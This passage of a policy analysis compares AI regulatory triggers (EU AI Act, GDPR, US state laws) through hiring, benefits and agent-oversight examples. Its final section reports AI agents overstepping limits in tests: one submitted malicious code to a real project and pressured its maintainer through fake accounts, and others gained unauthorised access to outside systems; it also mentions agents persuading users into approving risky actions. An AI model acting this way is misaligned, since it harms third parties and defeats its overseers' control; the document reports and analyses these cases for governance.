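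Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, policing and border control. Filtering job applications is on the list, and so is scoring people's creditworthiness. The developer of a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. (AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices can become high-risk by a separate route.)

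The list is based on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the developer describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under the list. In California, by contrast, a tool can fall outside the rules if a qualified person reviews its output.

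The EU AI Act takes reliance into account through an exemption in Article 6(3). A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Colorado's act has almost the same phrase, but an investigator there reviews a particular refusal after it happens, while a developer under the EU Act has to judge in advance what influence its product will have.

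The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must document each model, explain it to the companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 51 classifies some of these models as having "systemic risk", based on their capabilities. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

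A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data takes about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

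A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. One criterion for designation is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This is the closest the rules on models come to measuring reliance, but it only counts business users and doesn't measure how much weight they give to the output.

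### The four conditions of Article 6(3)

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, treat the four conditions in Article 6(3) as a complete list. A developer needs to meet only one and doesn't have to assess the risk separately, though the Commission wants all four read narrowly.

The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks. A university's software can sort applications by the level of study applied for, and a visa office's software can put documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. The visa software would lose the exemption if it labelled some documents "less useful" or hid them, because it would then affect what the officer considers.

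A system can also qualify by improving the result of finished human work. Suppose a caseworker has written a decision refusing someone a benefit. Software could link each conclusion to its evidence, or make the decision easier to read, and still qualify. But if it proposes granting the benefit, it no longer qualifies because it is replacing the result.

The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them. A school might use one to check whether a teacher marked this year's essays more harshly than last year's. The system may lead someone to change a mark, but only after the teacher has finished marking and a person has properly reviewed the discrepancy. It is not allowed to suggest a new mark. This is the only one of the four conditions that mentions the quality of human review.

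The last condition covers tasks that prepare for an assessment. In one of the European Commission's examples, software gives a benefits officer the relevant laws and internal guidelines without analysing the applicant's case. Software that makes a specific recommendation about the case doesn't qualify. The Commission says such a recommendation plays "a decisive role", and it makes no exception for officers who are free to ignore the recommendation.

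These conditions replace a question about reliance with one about tasks, which is easier to check. An inspector can read the manual and run the software without reconstructing how an officer reached each decision. But officers may rely heavily on a system whose documented task looks harmless.

Developers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results, the Commission would classify the three modules as a whole. It treats AI agents the same way when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

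### Profiling

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work or whether they will repay a loan. Software that estimates the risk of a shipping container from its route and contents doesn't profile people. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling either.

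The rule can also protect the people who make decisions. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. Such a tool could qualify under the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and is therefore high-risk.

This rule removes most of the exemption for tools that score people. A tool whose score counts for 5% of a job applicant's marks would be high-risk, although it would not meet New York's decisive-factor test.

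### Who decides that a system is exempt

The developer makes the first assessment. Before selling the system, it must record the intended purpose, the listed use, which condition it relies on and why, and why it thinks the system doesn't profile anyone. It must show this record to a regulator on request and register the system in an EU database. This gives European regulators a list of systems to examine, whereas a New York employer that considers itself exempt files nothing. The list leaves out products that their developers believe have no listed use.

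Regulators can reclassify a system and order the developer to comply, and they can fine a developer that misclassified a system to get around the rules. When a system is exempt, the companies and agencies that use it are also exempt from the high-risk duties, so they have a stake in how the developer classifies it. The Commission encourages them to look the system up in the database but does not require it.

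Chatbots and other general-purpose systems are harder to classify because their developers advertise them for almost anything. If the developer doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as intended for those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the chatbot ranking CVs. This is stricter than Colorado's act, which lets a company protect itself fairly easily with a usage policy and careful marketing.

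If the developer excludes hiring as a use of its chatbot and an employer uses it to choose interviewees anyway, the employer may take on the developer's duties. It would then have to document and test a system it didn't build.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

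### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The changes to Article 22 of the GDPR are still under negotiation, but the EU has already amended the AI Act. It published the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

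One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest were still under development that month.

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. As of December 2026, the Act's capability trigger is in force but its reliance trigger is not.

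Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a developer sells the first copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. A private employer could buy such a tool in 2030 and owe applicants none of the Act's high-risk protections. Public authorities must bring even older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. Developers update most software often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption, but the rule gives developers a reason to put off major improvements.

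The Omnibus did not change the four conditions or the profiling rule. The Commission had wanted to stop registering exempt systems, but negotiators restored the requirement in May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. They also shortened the entry, so a developer no longer has to summarise why its system is exempt or list the countries where it sells the system. A journalist or rejected applicant can still see that a developer relied on, say, the preparatory-task condition, but not why the developer thinks it applies. Only the authorities can ask for the full assessment.

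The Omnibus also affects the employer that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool. The original developer must normally give such a company documentation and technical access. The developer is exempt if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which is when an employer is likely to need the help.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That fairly describes the exemption, which covers the same systems as before, but the delay does affect people whom employers and lenders score in the meantime.

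### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which few laws mention by name.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on developers, because automation bias also depends on the setting in which people work. A developer can hide a score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, but it can't reduce the reviewer's caseload or stop a manager from punishing staff who disagree with the software. Even if the doctors at Cigna had known about automation bias, they could still have had no file in front of them.

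Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the Act should require awareness instead of regulating the bias itself. The experiment with images of cells partly supports their doubt, because warning people that the AI could be wrong prevented only a minority of their errors.

Defenders of the Act can point to Article 26, which covers the workplace and requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions say that a reviewer needs ten minutes per file, an employer that allows one minute breaks the Act. This defence is good in principle, but a company that sells software to save time has little reason to write such an instruction, and the Act doesn't define "support".

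The Omnibus has also weakened a related duty. The Act originally required deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Deployers now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias. Most of those standards are unfinished, so they could still include it. For example, a standard might require developers to test, before a system goes on sale, whether reviewers catch planted errors.

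### The hiring example under Article 6(3)

The European Commission's draft describes a tool very similar to the one in the hiring example. It ranks applicants, produces lists such as "top 5 candidates", and leaves recruiters free to override it. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. It adds that a tool that evaluates candidates can be high-risk without determining who gets the job, as long as it "appreciably influences" the process.

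The firm's tool scores all 500 applicants on their suitability, so it profiles them and cannot be exempt. It wouldn't meet any of the four conditions anyway. The table shows how the answer would change if the firm used software for other tasks.

| What the software does | Probable result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Converts 500 CVs to one format | Exempt: preparatory task |
| Puts degrees into standard categories without judging them | Exempt: preparatory task |
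| Scores everyone, and the recruiter reads all 500 files | High-risk |
| Scores everyone, and the recruiter sees only the top 50 | High-risk |
| Corrects the wording of the recruiter's finished rejection letters | Exempt: improves finished work |
| Compares the recruiter's ten choices with earlier ones | Exempt if it profiles neither applicants nor the recruiter |

Reading the other 450 files might take the firm outside California's rules, and giving the score a lower weight than other criteria might take it outside New York's, but neither would make a difference under the EU AI Act. A simple rule that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably falls outside the Act, because the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, and this rule only checks a fact.

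From December 2027, if the tool is new or significantly changed, its developer would have to check the training data for bias before selling it. That check might reveal why women reach the top 50 at 0.72 times the rate of men. The firm would have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and choose a competent person to oversee the system.

However, nobody would have to open the 450 files. The recruiter can already look at any application and reverse the tool's result, so the design may satisfy Article 14 even if the recruiter never does either. Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act, does restrict these rejections of unread applications.

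### A summary that settles the case

Suppose a public agency uses a language model to condense each 40-page application for a disability benefit into half a page. The model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the Act doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. The company that built the summary tool registers it as preparatory because it gives no score or recommendation, and instructs officers in the manual to read the full file. But each officer has 30 cases a day, or 15 minutes per case, and soon reads only the summaries.

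If 3% of the summaries leave out a specialist's letter that would have changed the result, 300 of 10,000 applicants get the wrong decision. The tool settled these decisions by determining what the officer knew, even though it recommended none of them. Because the tool is exempt, the Act doesn't require its developer to test its accuracy or the agency to appoint a competent overseer.

The European Commission's draft may close part of this gap. An exempt visa tool must not hide documents, and leaving a letter out of a summary has much the same effect. A summary that adds that the applicant "seems able to work" evaluates the person and is very probably profiling. A developer whose summaries contain only facts could reply that the Commission allows software to change how data is presented, and that it intended officers to read the whole file. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose,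 and a regulator would have to visit the agency to find out that officers don't read the whole file.

A lower compute threshold would do little to help these applicants. A model ten times the size could leave out the same letter, and the developer of a model with systemic risk has to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, not for letters missing from benefit files.

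Other reliance triggers might not cover the tool either. Colorado's exclusion for summaries would probably exempt it. Article 22 of the GDPR probably wouldn't cover it, because this officer actually weighs each case, even though the evidence is half a page long.

The agency could discover the problem by comparing 100 randomly chosen summaries with the full files. If 3% of all summaries omit something decisive, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 15 minutes per summary, the check would take 25 hours, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to do it for an exempt system.

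## AI agents whose users approve their actions

The summary tool in the benefits office does one task and leaves the decision to an officer. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, acting through tools such as a browser or an email account, with little or no human input between steps. Reliance triggers mostly assume that software produces an output about someone and a person then decides what to do with it, but an agent's user may see only the last of several thousand steps.

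Suppose the firm in the hiring example has an agent run the whole hiring process. A manager asks it to find a bookkeeper. The agent writes the advert, sets the selection criteria, looks through 3,000 online profiles and invites 200 people to apply. When 500 people have applied, it rejects 460 and interviews the other 40 by message. It then rejects 38 of those and gives the manager half a page on each of the two finalists. The manager spends ten minutes comparing them and approves one.

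The agent takes about 4,900 actions, counting three per application, ten messages per interview, and one for each profile. The manager approves only the last, the job offer.

### Which steps the four laws cover

The table shows how the four reliance tests would probably apply to each step if the firm were in the relevant place.

| What the agent does | GDPR | New York City | California | Colorado |
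|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the advert and sets the criteria | No | No | No | No |
| Passes over 2,800 of the 3,000 profiles | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Rejects 460 applicants | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses what to ask 40 people | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Rejects 38 people after the interviews | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises two finalists for the manager | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the manager reads only the summaries | Unclear |

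The tests work well for the 498 people whom the agent rejected, because no person considered them. New York's test is slightly less certain to apply, because it covers "simplified" outputs such as scores, and an agent can reject someone with a paragraph of reasons and no score. The city could argue that sorting people into rejected and not rejected is a classification, which is also a simplified output.

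The tests affect the earlier steps much less. If the agent advertises for "a recent graduate", or posts the advert only on a site that few women use, it changes who applies without making a decision about anyone. Colorado's act excludes both advertising and drafting.

The 2,800 people whom the agent didn't invite have not applied for the job. New York's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so the rules don't cover them. The other laws might cover the search if missing an invitation counts as losing a job opportunity. That is doubtful, since anyone who sees the advert can still apply. Most of the 2,800 will never learn that the agent looked at their profiles, so they are unlikely to complain.

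### A criterion that nobody chose

The agent's rejection of each candidate probably counts as a decision, along with the manager's choice of a bookkeeper. The firm would like to say that only the manager's choice counts, but European and Californian authorities have rejected similar arguments about earlier screening. The agent's most important choice may still be one that no test treats as a decision.

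Suppose the agent concluded, before it posted the advert, that applicants must have used a particular accounting package. Of the 460 people the agent rejected, 300 had not used the package, although a competent bookkeeper could learn it in a week. The criterion settled those 300 cases before anyone had applied. Article 22 and Colorado's presumption both require a decision to concern a particular person, and the choice of criterion did not.

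The laws do cover the 300 rejections that followed, but a person who reviewed any one of them would find that the agent had applied the criterion correctly. The mistake is in the criterion, which a reviewer who looks at one file at a time may never question.

Colorado's October draft could even help the firm, because it accepts consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence that a tool did not influence a decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce defends such cut-offs on the grounds that people set them, but in this case the agent set the cut-off itself. The attorney general could fix this by accepting only criteria that a person chose.

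The timing of approval is another difficulty. A reviewer in the earlier examples sees an output and then decides, but an agent can send 460 rejection emails on Tuesday and report them in a log on Friday, when the manager can only try to reverse them. Many agents also let users approve actions in advance by switching on automatic approval before the agent starts. California's test deals with advance approval fairly well on paper, because it requires the reviewer to analyse the output, which doesn't exist yet when the user gives that approval.

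### The payroll experience missing from the summary

One finalist told the agent in her interview that she had run payroll, the hardest part of the job, for 200 people. The agent's summary mentions her "six years of bookkeeping in retail" but not the payroll work, and the manager chooses the other finalist.

New York's rules probably don't cover this choice, since no score or ranking separated the finalists. The GDPR probably doesn't either, because the manager made a real choice. A regulator following the Dutch authority's advice might object, though, that the manager couldn't consider what the summary left out. California's test protects the rejected finalist most. It would cover the choice because a manager who read only the two half-pages analysed no other information. If the manager had opened the interview transcripts, the choice might have fallen outside California's rules, but the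 manager would have had a good chance of finding the payroll experience.

In Colorado, the exclusion for summaries doesn't apply to a system that also makes a recommendation, and this agent recommended two finalists. The firm could try to avoid this by buying a separate tool for the summaries. Even without the exclusion, the presumption of influence would not help the rejected finalist much. The agent recommended her, so its recommendation doesn't match the outcome, and a neutral summary neither matches nor contradicts the outcome, so an investigator would have to show that one missing sentence changed the manager's mind.

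The benefits agency could find omissions by comparing summaries with full files. That check is weaker for an agent, because the agent also decides what goes into the file. If the agent never asked the finalist about payroll, the summary would match the transcript and the check would miss the omission.

Errors can also look more convincing as an agent repeats them. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agents by the ICO, the UK data regulator, warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent produces false but plausible information and passes it on to databases or other agents. Suppose the agent misreads a CV and records that an applicant has no accounting qualification. The error may then appear in the applicant's profile, the interview notes and the final ranking. A manager who checks all three finds that they agree, although they all rest on the same mistake.

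Colorado's exclusion for drafting raises a similar problem, because an agent can draft the manager's reasons for choosing one finalist over the other. Regulators ask for written reasons as evidence that a person judged independently, but reasons drafted by an agent would be evidence only that the manager accepted them.

### When the reviewer is another AI

All four tests assume that the reviewer is a person. But developers already use AI to review agents' actions, mainly because people can't keep up. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has an automatic review mode in which a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, checks those that need judgment. Many routine commands skip the classifier because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sealed-off test environment. The company reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. When it blocks one,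 it sends an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to do the same thing. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

Those figures show how rarely the classifier disturbs people. They don't show how many harmful actions it lets through.

The ICO expects that organisations with many agents may have to rely on "supervisor agents". Suppose the hiring firm adds one, and it flags 20 of the 460 rejections for the manager to read. The other 440 are as automated as before. The supervisor may still be useful if it catches errors, but it doesn't provide human involvement that counts under California's test or Article 22. It may also miss the hiring agent's errors, especially if both run on the same model.

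### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the available data come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including many in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval of all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions.

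Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, rather than abandoning oversight.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The news site The Decoder describes the increase as slight. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks, whereas someone who has switched on automatic approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore come from users objecting in a different way rather than more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And users don't always interrupt because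 they caught a mistake. In 17% of cases, they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. These estimates could be too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. They could also be too low, because a company might have had staff check the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see them.

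Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The figure is weak evidence about hiring, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering and because an agent can reject an applicant by taking no action.

Approval rates are another common measure, and they have the same weakness as override rates. In an article about a Claude Code feature intended to reduce permission requests, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of such requests. This figure could reflect approval fatigue, meaning that users approve requests without reading them because there are so many, but careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

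The order and speed of a user's answers would reveal more than the approval rate. Suppose a user refuses 14 of an agent's 200 requests, a 93% approval rate. If the refusals are spread evenly and the user takes several seconds over each request, the user is probably reading them. If all 14 refusals come in the first 50 requests and the user approves the last 150 in under a second each, fatigue is much more likely. An agent's log could record each answer and how long it took.

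Google measures people's part in AI-assisted work differently. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but humans remain involved. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). In April, however, Google had said that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

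The two figures are compatible because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures whether a person took part. If an engineer describes a change in one sentence, lets an AI write it and approves the result, the AI wrote the whole change and a human steered it. The 88% figure doesn't distinguish this engineer from one who rewrote half of the code, or show whether either found any errors.

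For the bookkeeper's job, the rate of human involvement depends heavily on whether one counts vacancies or applicants. It is 100% by vacancy, because a human steered the only one, but 0.4% by applicant, because the manager considered two of the 500 people.

### Approving everything or approving at checkpoints

Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells agents, but the hiring example supports its argument. A manager with one hour to approve all 4,900 actions in that example would have about 0.7 seconds for each, less than Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

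It is less clear what should replace universal approval. Anthropic wants people to be able to monitor agents effectively and intervene when it matters. This suits programming, where a mistake often makes a test fail or a program crash. But if an agent screening job applicants wrongly rejects a bookkeeper, no error message appears, and the manager has no reason to intervene. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check and that other fields may be slower to move away from step-by-step approval.

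Agents can also stop to ask the user for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. This is useful, but the software then partly determines which choices a person sees, and an agent that is confident in a bad criterion will not ask about it.

Singapore's approach lies between constant approval and general monitoring. In January 2026 its government published a framework for organisations that use agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as guidance. According to FutureCIO, the framework says organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define "significant checkpoints" where a person must approve the next step. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that it recommends regular audits and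 real-time monitoring, partly because of automation bias. Fintech News Singapore reports that the regulator is concerned people may trust a system too much because it has worked well in the past. Anthropic's data can't show whether this is happening, because users should rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience, whether they are becoming careless or have good reason to trust the agent.

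With the same hour, the manager could spend ten minutes at each of six checkpoints:

1. the advert and the selection criteria, before anyone applies
2. the list of people to invite
3. a random sample of rejected applications
4. the interview questions
5. the finalists' full transcripts
6. the offer

The manager would have a good chance of noticing the unnecessary accounting package at the first checkpoint and the payroll experience at the fifth. The agent actually asked for only one approval, and neither was visible at that point. Even with six checkpoints, the firm would still be subject to California's rules and Article 22, because most of the rejected applicants would have had no individual review.

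### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes grading agents on five levels according to what their users do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can build agents at all five levels from the same model. In this respect the levels resemble a reliance trigger more than a capability trigger. The table applies them to the hiring agent.

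| Level | The user's role | What the manager would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the search and make the choices, with the agent helping on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work, perhaps by doing the interviews, and take over any task at will |
| 3 | Consultant | Answer the agent's questions about the job and ask for changes while the agent does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Respond only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
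| 5 | Observer | Read the log and, in an emergency, switch the agent off |

The agent that found the bookkeeper is at level 4. It would have been closer to level 3 if it had asked the manager which skills mattered before setting the criteria, and again before choosing the finalists.

Other frameworks have adopted the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It compares the levels with those of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers already use. A lawmaker who borrowed the level names would need to define them carefully, because "consultant" has two meanings. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes an older scale in which the AI is the consultant and has a smaller role than a "collaborator". In Feng and colleagues' scale,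 the user is the consultant, and an agent with a consultant is more autonomous than one with a collaborator.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to show which level an agent has reached. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body, along with evidence that it operates at a given level and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would need to renew the certificate.

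The proposed test starts with the agent working alone. If it succeeds at the tasks, it is at level 5. If it fails, a helper joins in, first by approving and rejecting actions, then by answering questions, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed.

### Can nominal sign-off make someone an approver?

A deployer could easily meet the description of level 4 with nominal approval, because the level requires the agent to stop and ask but doesn't require the person to read the request. In the proposed test, a helper could approve every request unread, and a level 4 agent would still get all the approvals it needed. The test also uses a helper chosen for the evaluation, so it can't show how a busy manager will behave six months later.

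Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for level 4, and warn that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also point out that if a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. They designed the levels to help developers and evaluators, and don't suggest that having a user approve an agent's actions should exempt anyone from a law.

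If strict duties began at level 5, a firm could avoid them by adding an approval button. A legislature might still be tempted to set duties by level, because five numbered levels are easy to write into a statute. It would be safer to treat level 4 agents as level 5 unless the deployer can show that its approvers catch bad requests. The deployer could test its approvers by planting a plainly wrong request, such as one to reject an applicant for lacking a qualification listed at the top of the CV.

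User involvement is harder to fake at the lower levels, since an agent at level 2 or 3 needs ideas, preferences or work from its user. A manager could answer "whatever you think" to every question from a level 3 agent, but the log would record those answers, and an inspector could spot them much more easily than approvals given without reading the request.

### Permissions, spending limits and reversibility

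A law could apply according to what an agent can do without approval, rather than how much attention a person paid. An agent's settings usually show this. The ICO describes an agent that may spend up to a certain amount on purchases and must ask permission to spend more. An organisation can also restrict which files an agent may open, or require it to ask before it uses certain personal information.

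The ICO has concluded that the design of an agent affects how data protection law applies to it. In its summary, it stresses choices about data, tools and control measures. The report is not formal guidance, as the privacy-law blog Inside Privacy points out, and the regulator is preparing a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In March 2026 it published a separate report on its expectations for automated hiring decisions, according to the compliance company NAVEX.

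*The autonomous governance frontier*, by the law firm Freeths, goes further and matches oversight to risk. Administrative agents need periodic checks of their logs, financial agents need a person's approval above a set amount, and a person must review every rejection in recruitment. In the hiring example, the recruitment rule would require the manager to review 498 applications, so the agent would save much less time.

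A permission-based trigger has an advantage over the tests in the earlier sections because an inspector can read a spending limit before anyone is harmed, without having to work out how much weight a manager gave to a summary. The trigger also reflects how a model is used better than training compute does, because two firms can give the same model very different permissions.

A useful spending limit would cap the total as well as each purchase, because an agent that may spend $1,000 at a time could otherwise make 50 purchases of $990 and spend $49,500 without asking. Anthropic's users switched on automatic approval more often as they gained experience, so an inspector would need a record of past settings as well as the current ones. Even a setting that requires approval doesn't show whether people have read what they are approving.

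Reversibility is hard to define because a decision can become harder to reverse over time. The firm can withdraw a rejection email in five minutes, but only while the job is open. Once the new bookkeeper starts work, a successful appeal would help the person who should have had the job much less. In Colorado the firm would have 30 days to explain the rejection, and it could easily have filled the post by then. A law could keep such decisions reversible by requiring a delay, for example two weeks, between the agent's rejections and the job offer. The delay would slow the firm's hiring and might lose it a good candidate, but rejected applicants could ask for a human review while the job was still open.

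The greatest weakness of these triggers is that an agent can decide people's cases with hardly any permissions. Suppose the firm lets its agent read the 500 applications and write a list of two names. The agent can't send emails, spend money or delete anything, and the manager can ignore the list. Judged by its permissions alone, it is one of the safest agents in the company. But if the manager interviews only those two people, the agent has eliminated the other 498 applicants.

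A law on agents could therefore use permissions for payments, deletions and messages, and keep a reliance test for decisions about people. That test would be easier to apply than it was for a recruiter with a list of scores, because the agent's log can record which applications a person opened before the firm chose. For the bookkeeper's job, the manager opened no applications and read only the two summaries.

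## Frontier models that can do harm without displacing a human decision

The hiring agent rejected 498 people because a manager had let it, but in July 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did things that nobody had asked it to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked the agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network as a hacking exercise. While attempting this, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

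AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), agents went beyond their task in ten runs, nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

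AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in this form. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety classifiers built into its public model, Fable 5. Those organisations use the model in conditions somewhat closer to those of the test.

The agent may have believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulated settings and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

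None of the reliance tests would have applied. AISI had not delegated a decision about anyone's job, loan, home or medical care. The only human decision involved was whether to accept some code, and the maintainer made it freely after looking at the evidence. Human review succeeded, and in Colorado's terms the agent's output did not affect the outcome.

A reliance test that covered every kind of decision would also have fit this case poorly, because it measures how much authority people have given a system, and here the agent went beyond the authority it had. A rule based on permissions, like the rules for agents that can spend money, would have fit better, because AISI had left the internet connection open.

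### Harms that involve no delegation

Supporters of capability triggers can point to other harms of this kind. If a criminal uses a model to help make a weapon, a person makes every decision, so more human involvement would not help. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they become its deployers and are unlikely to give any notice the law requires. A law can reduce these risks only by placing duties on the developer, such as testing for dangerous abilities and guarding the weights.

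A model can also do harm before it has any customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

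Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, examining 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incident as serious. Four incidents is a small number, but the search makes them look rarer than they are, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Even if such incidents are rare, a duty that begins when an employer or a bank starts using a product comes too late for them.

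### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's main law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so the law covers a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train initially and 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

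Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

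SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

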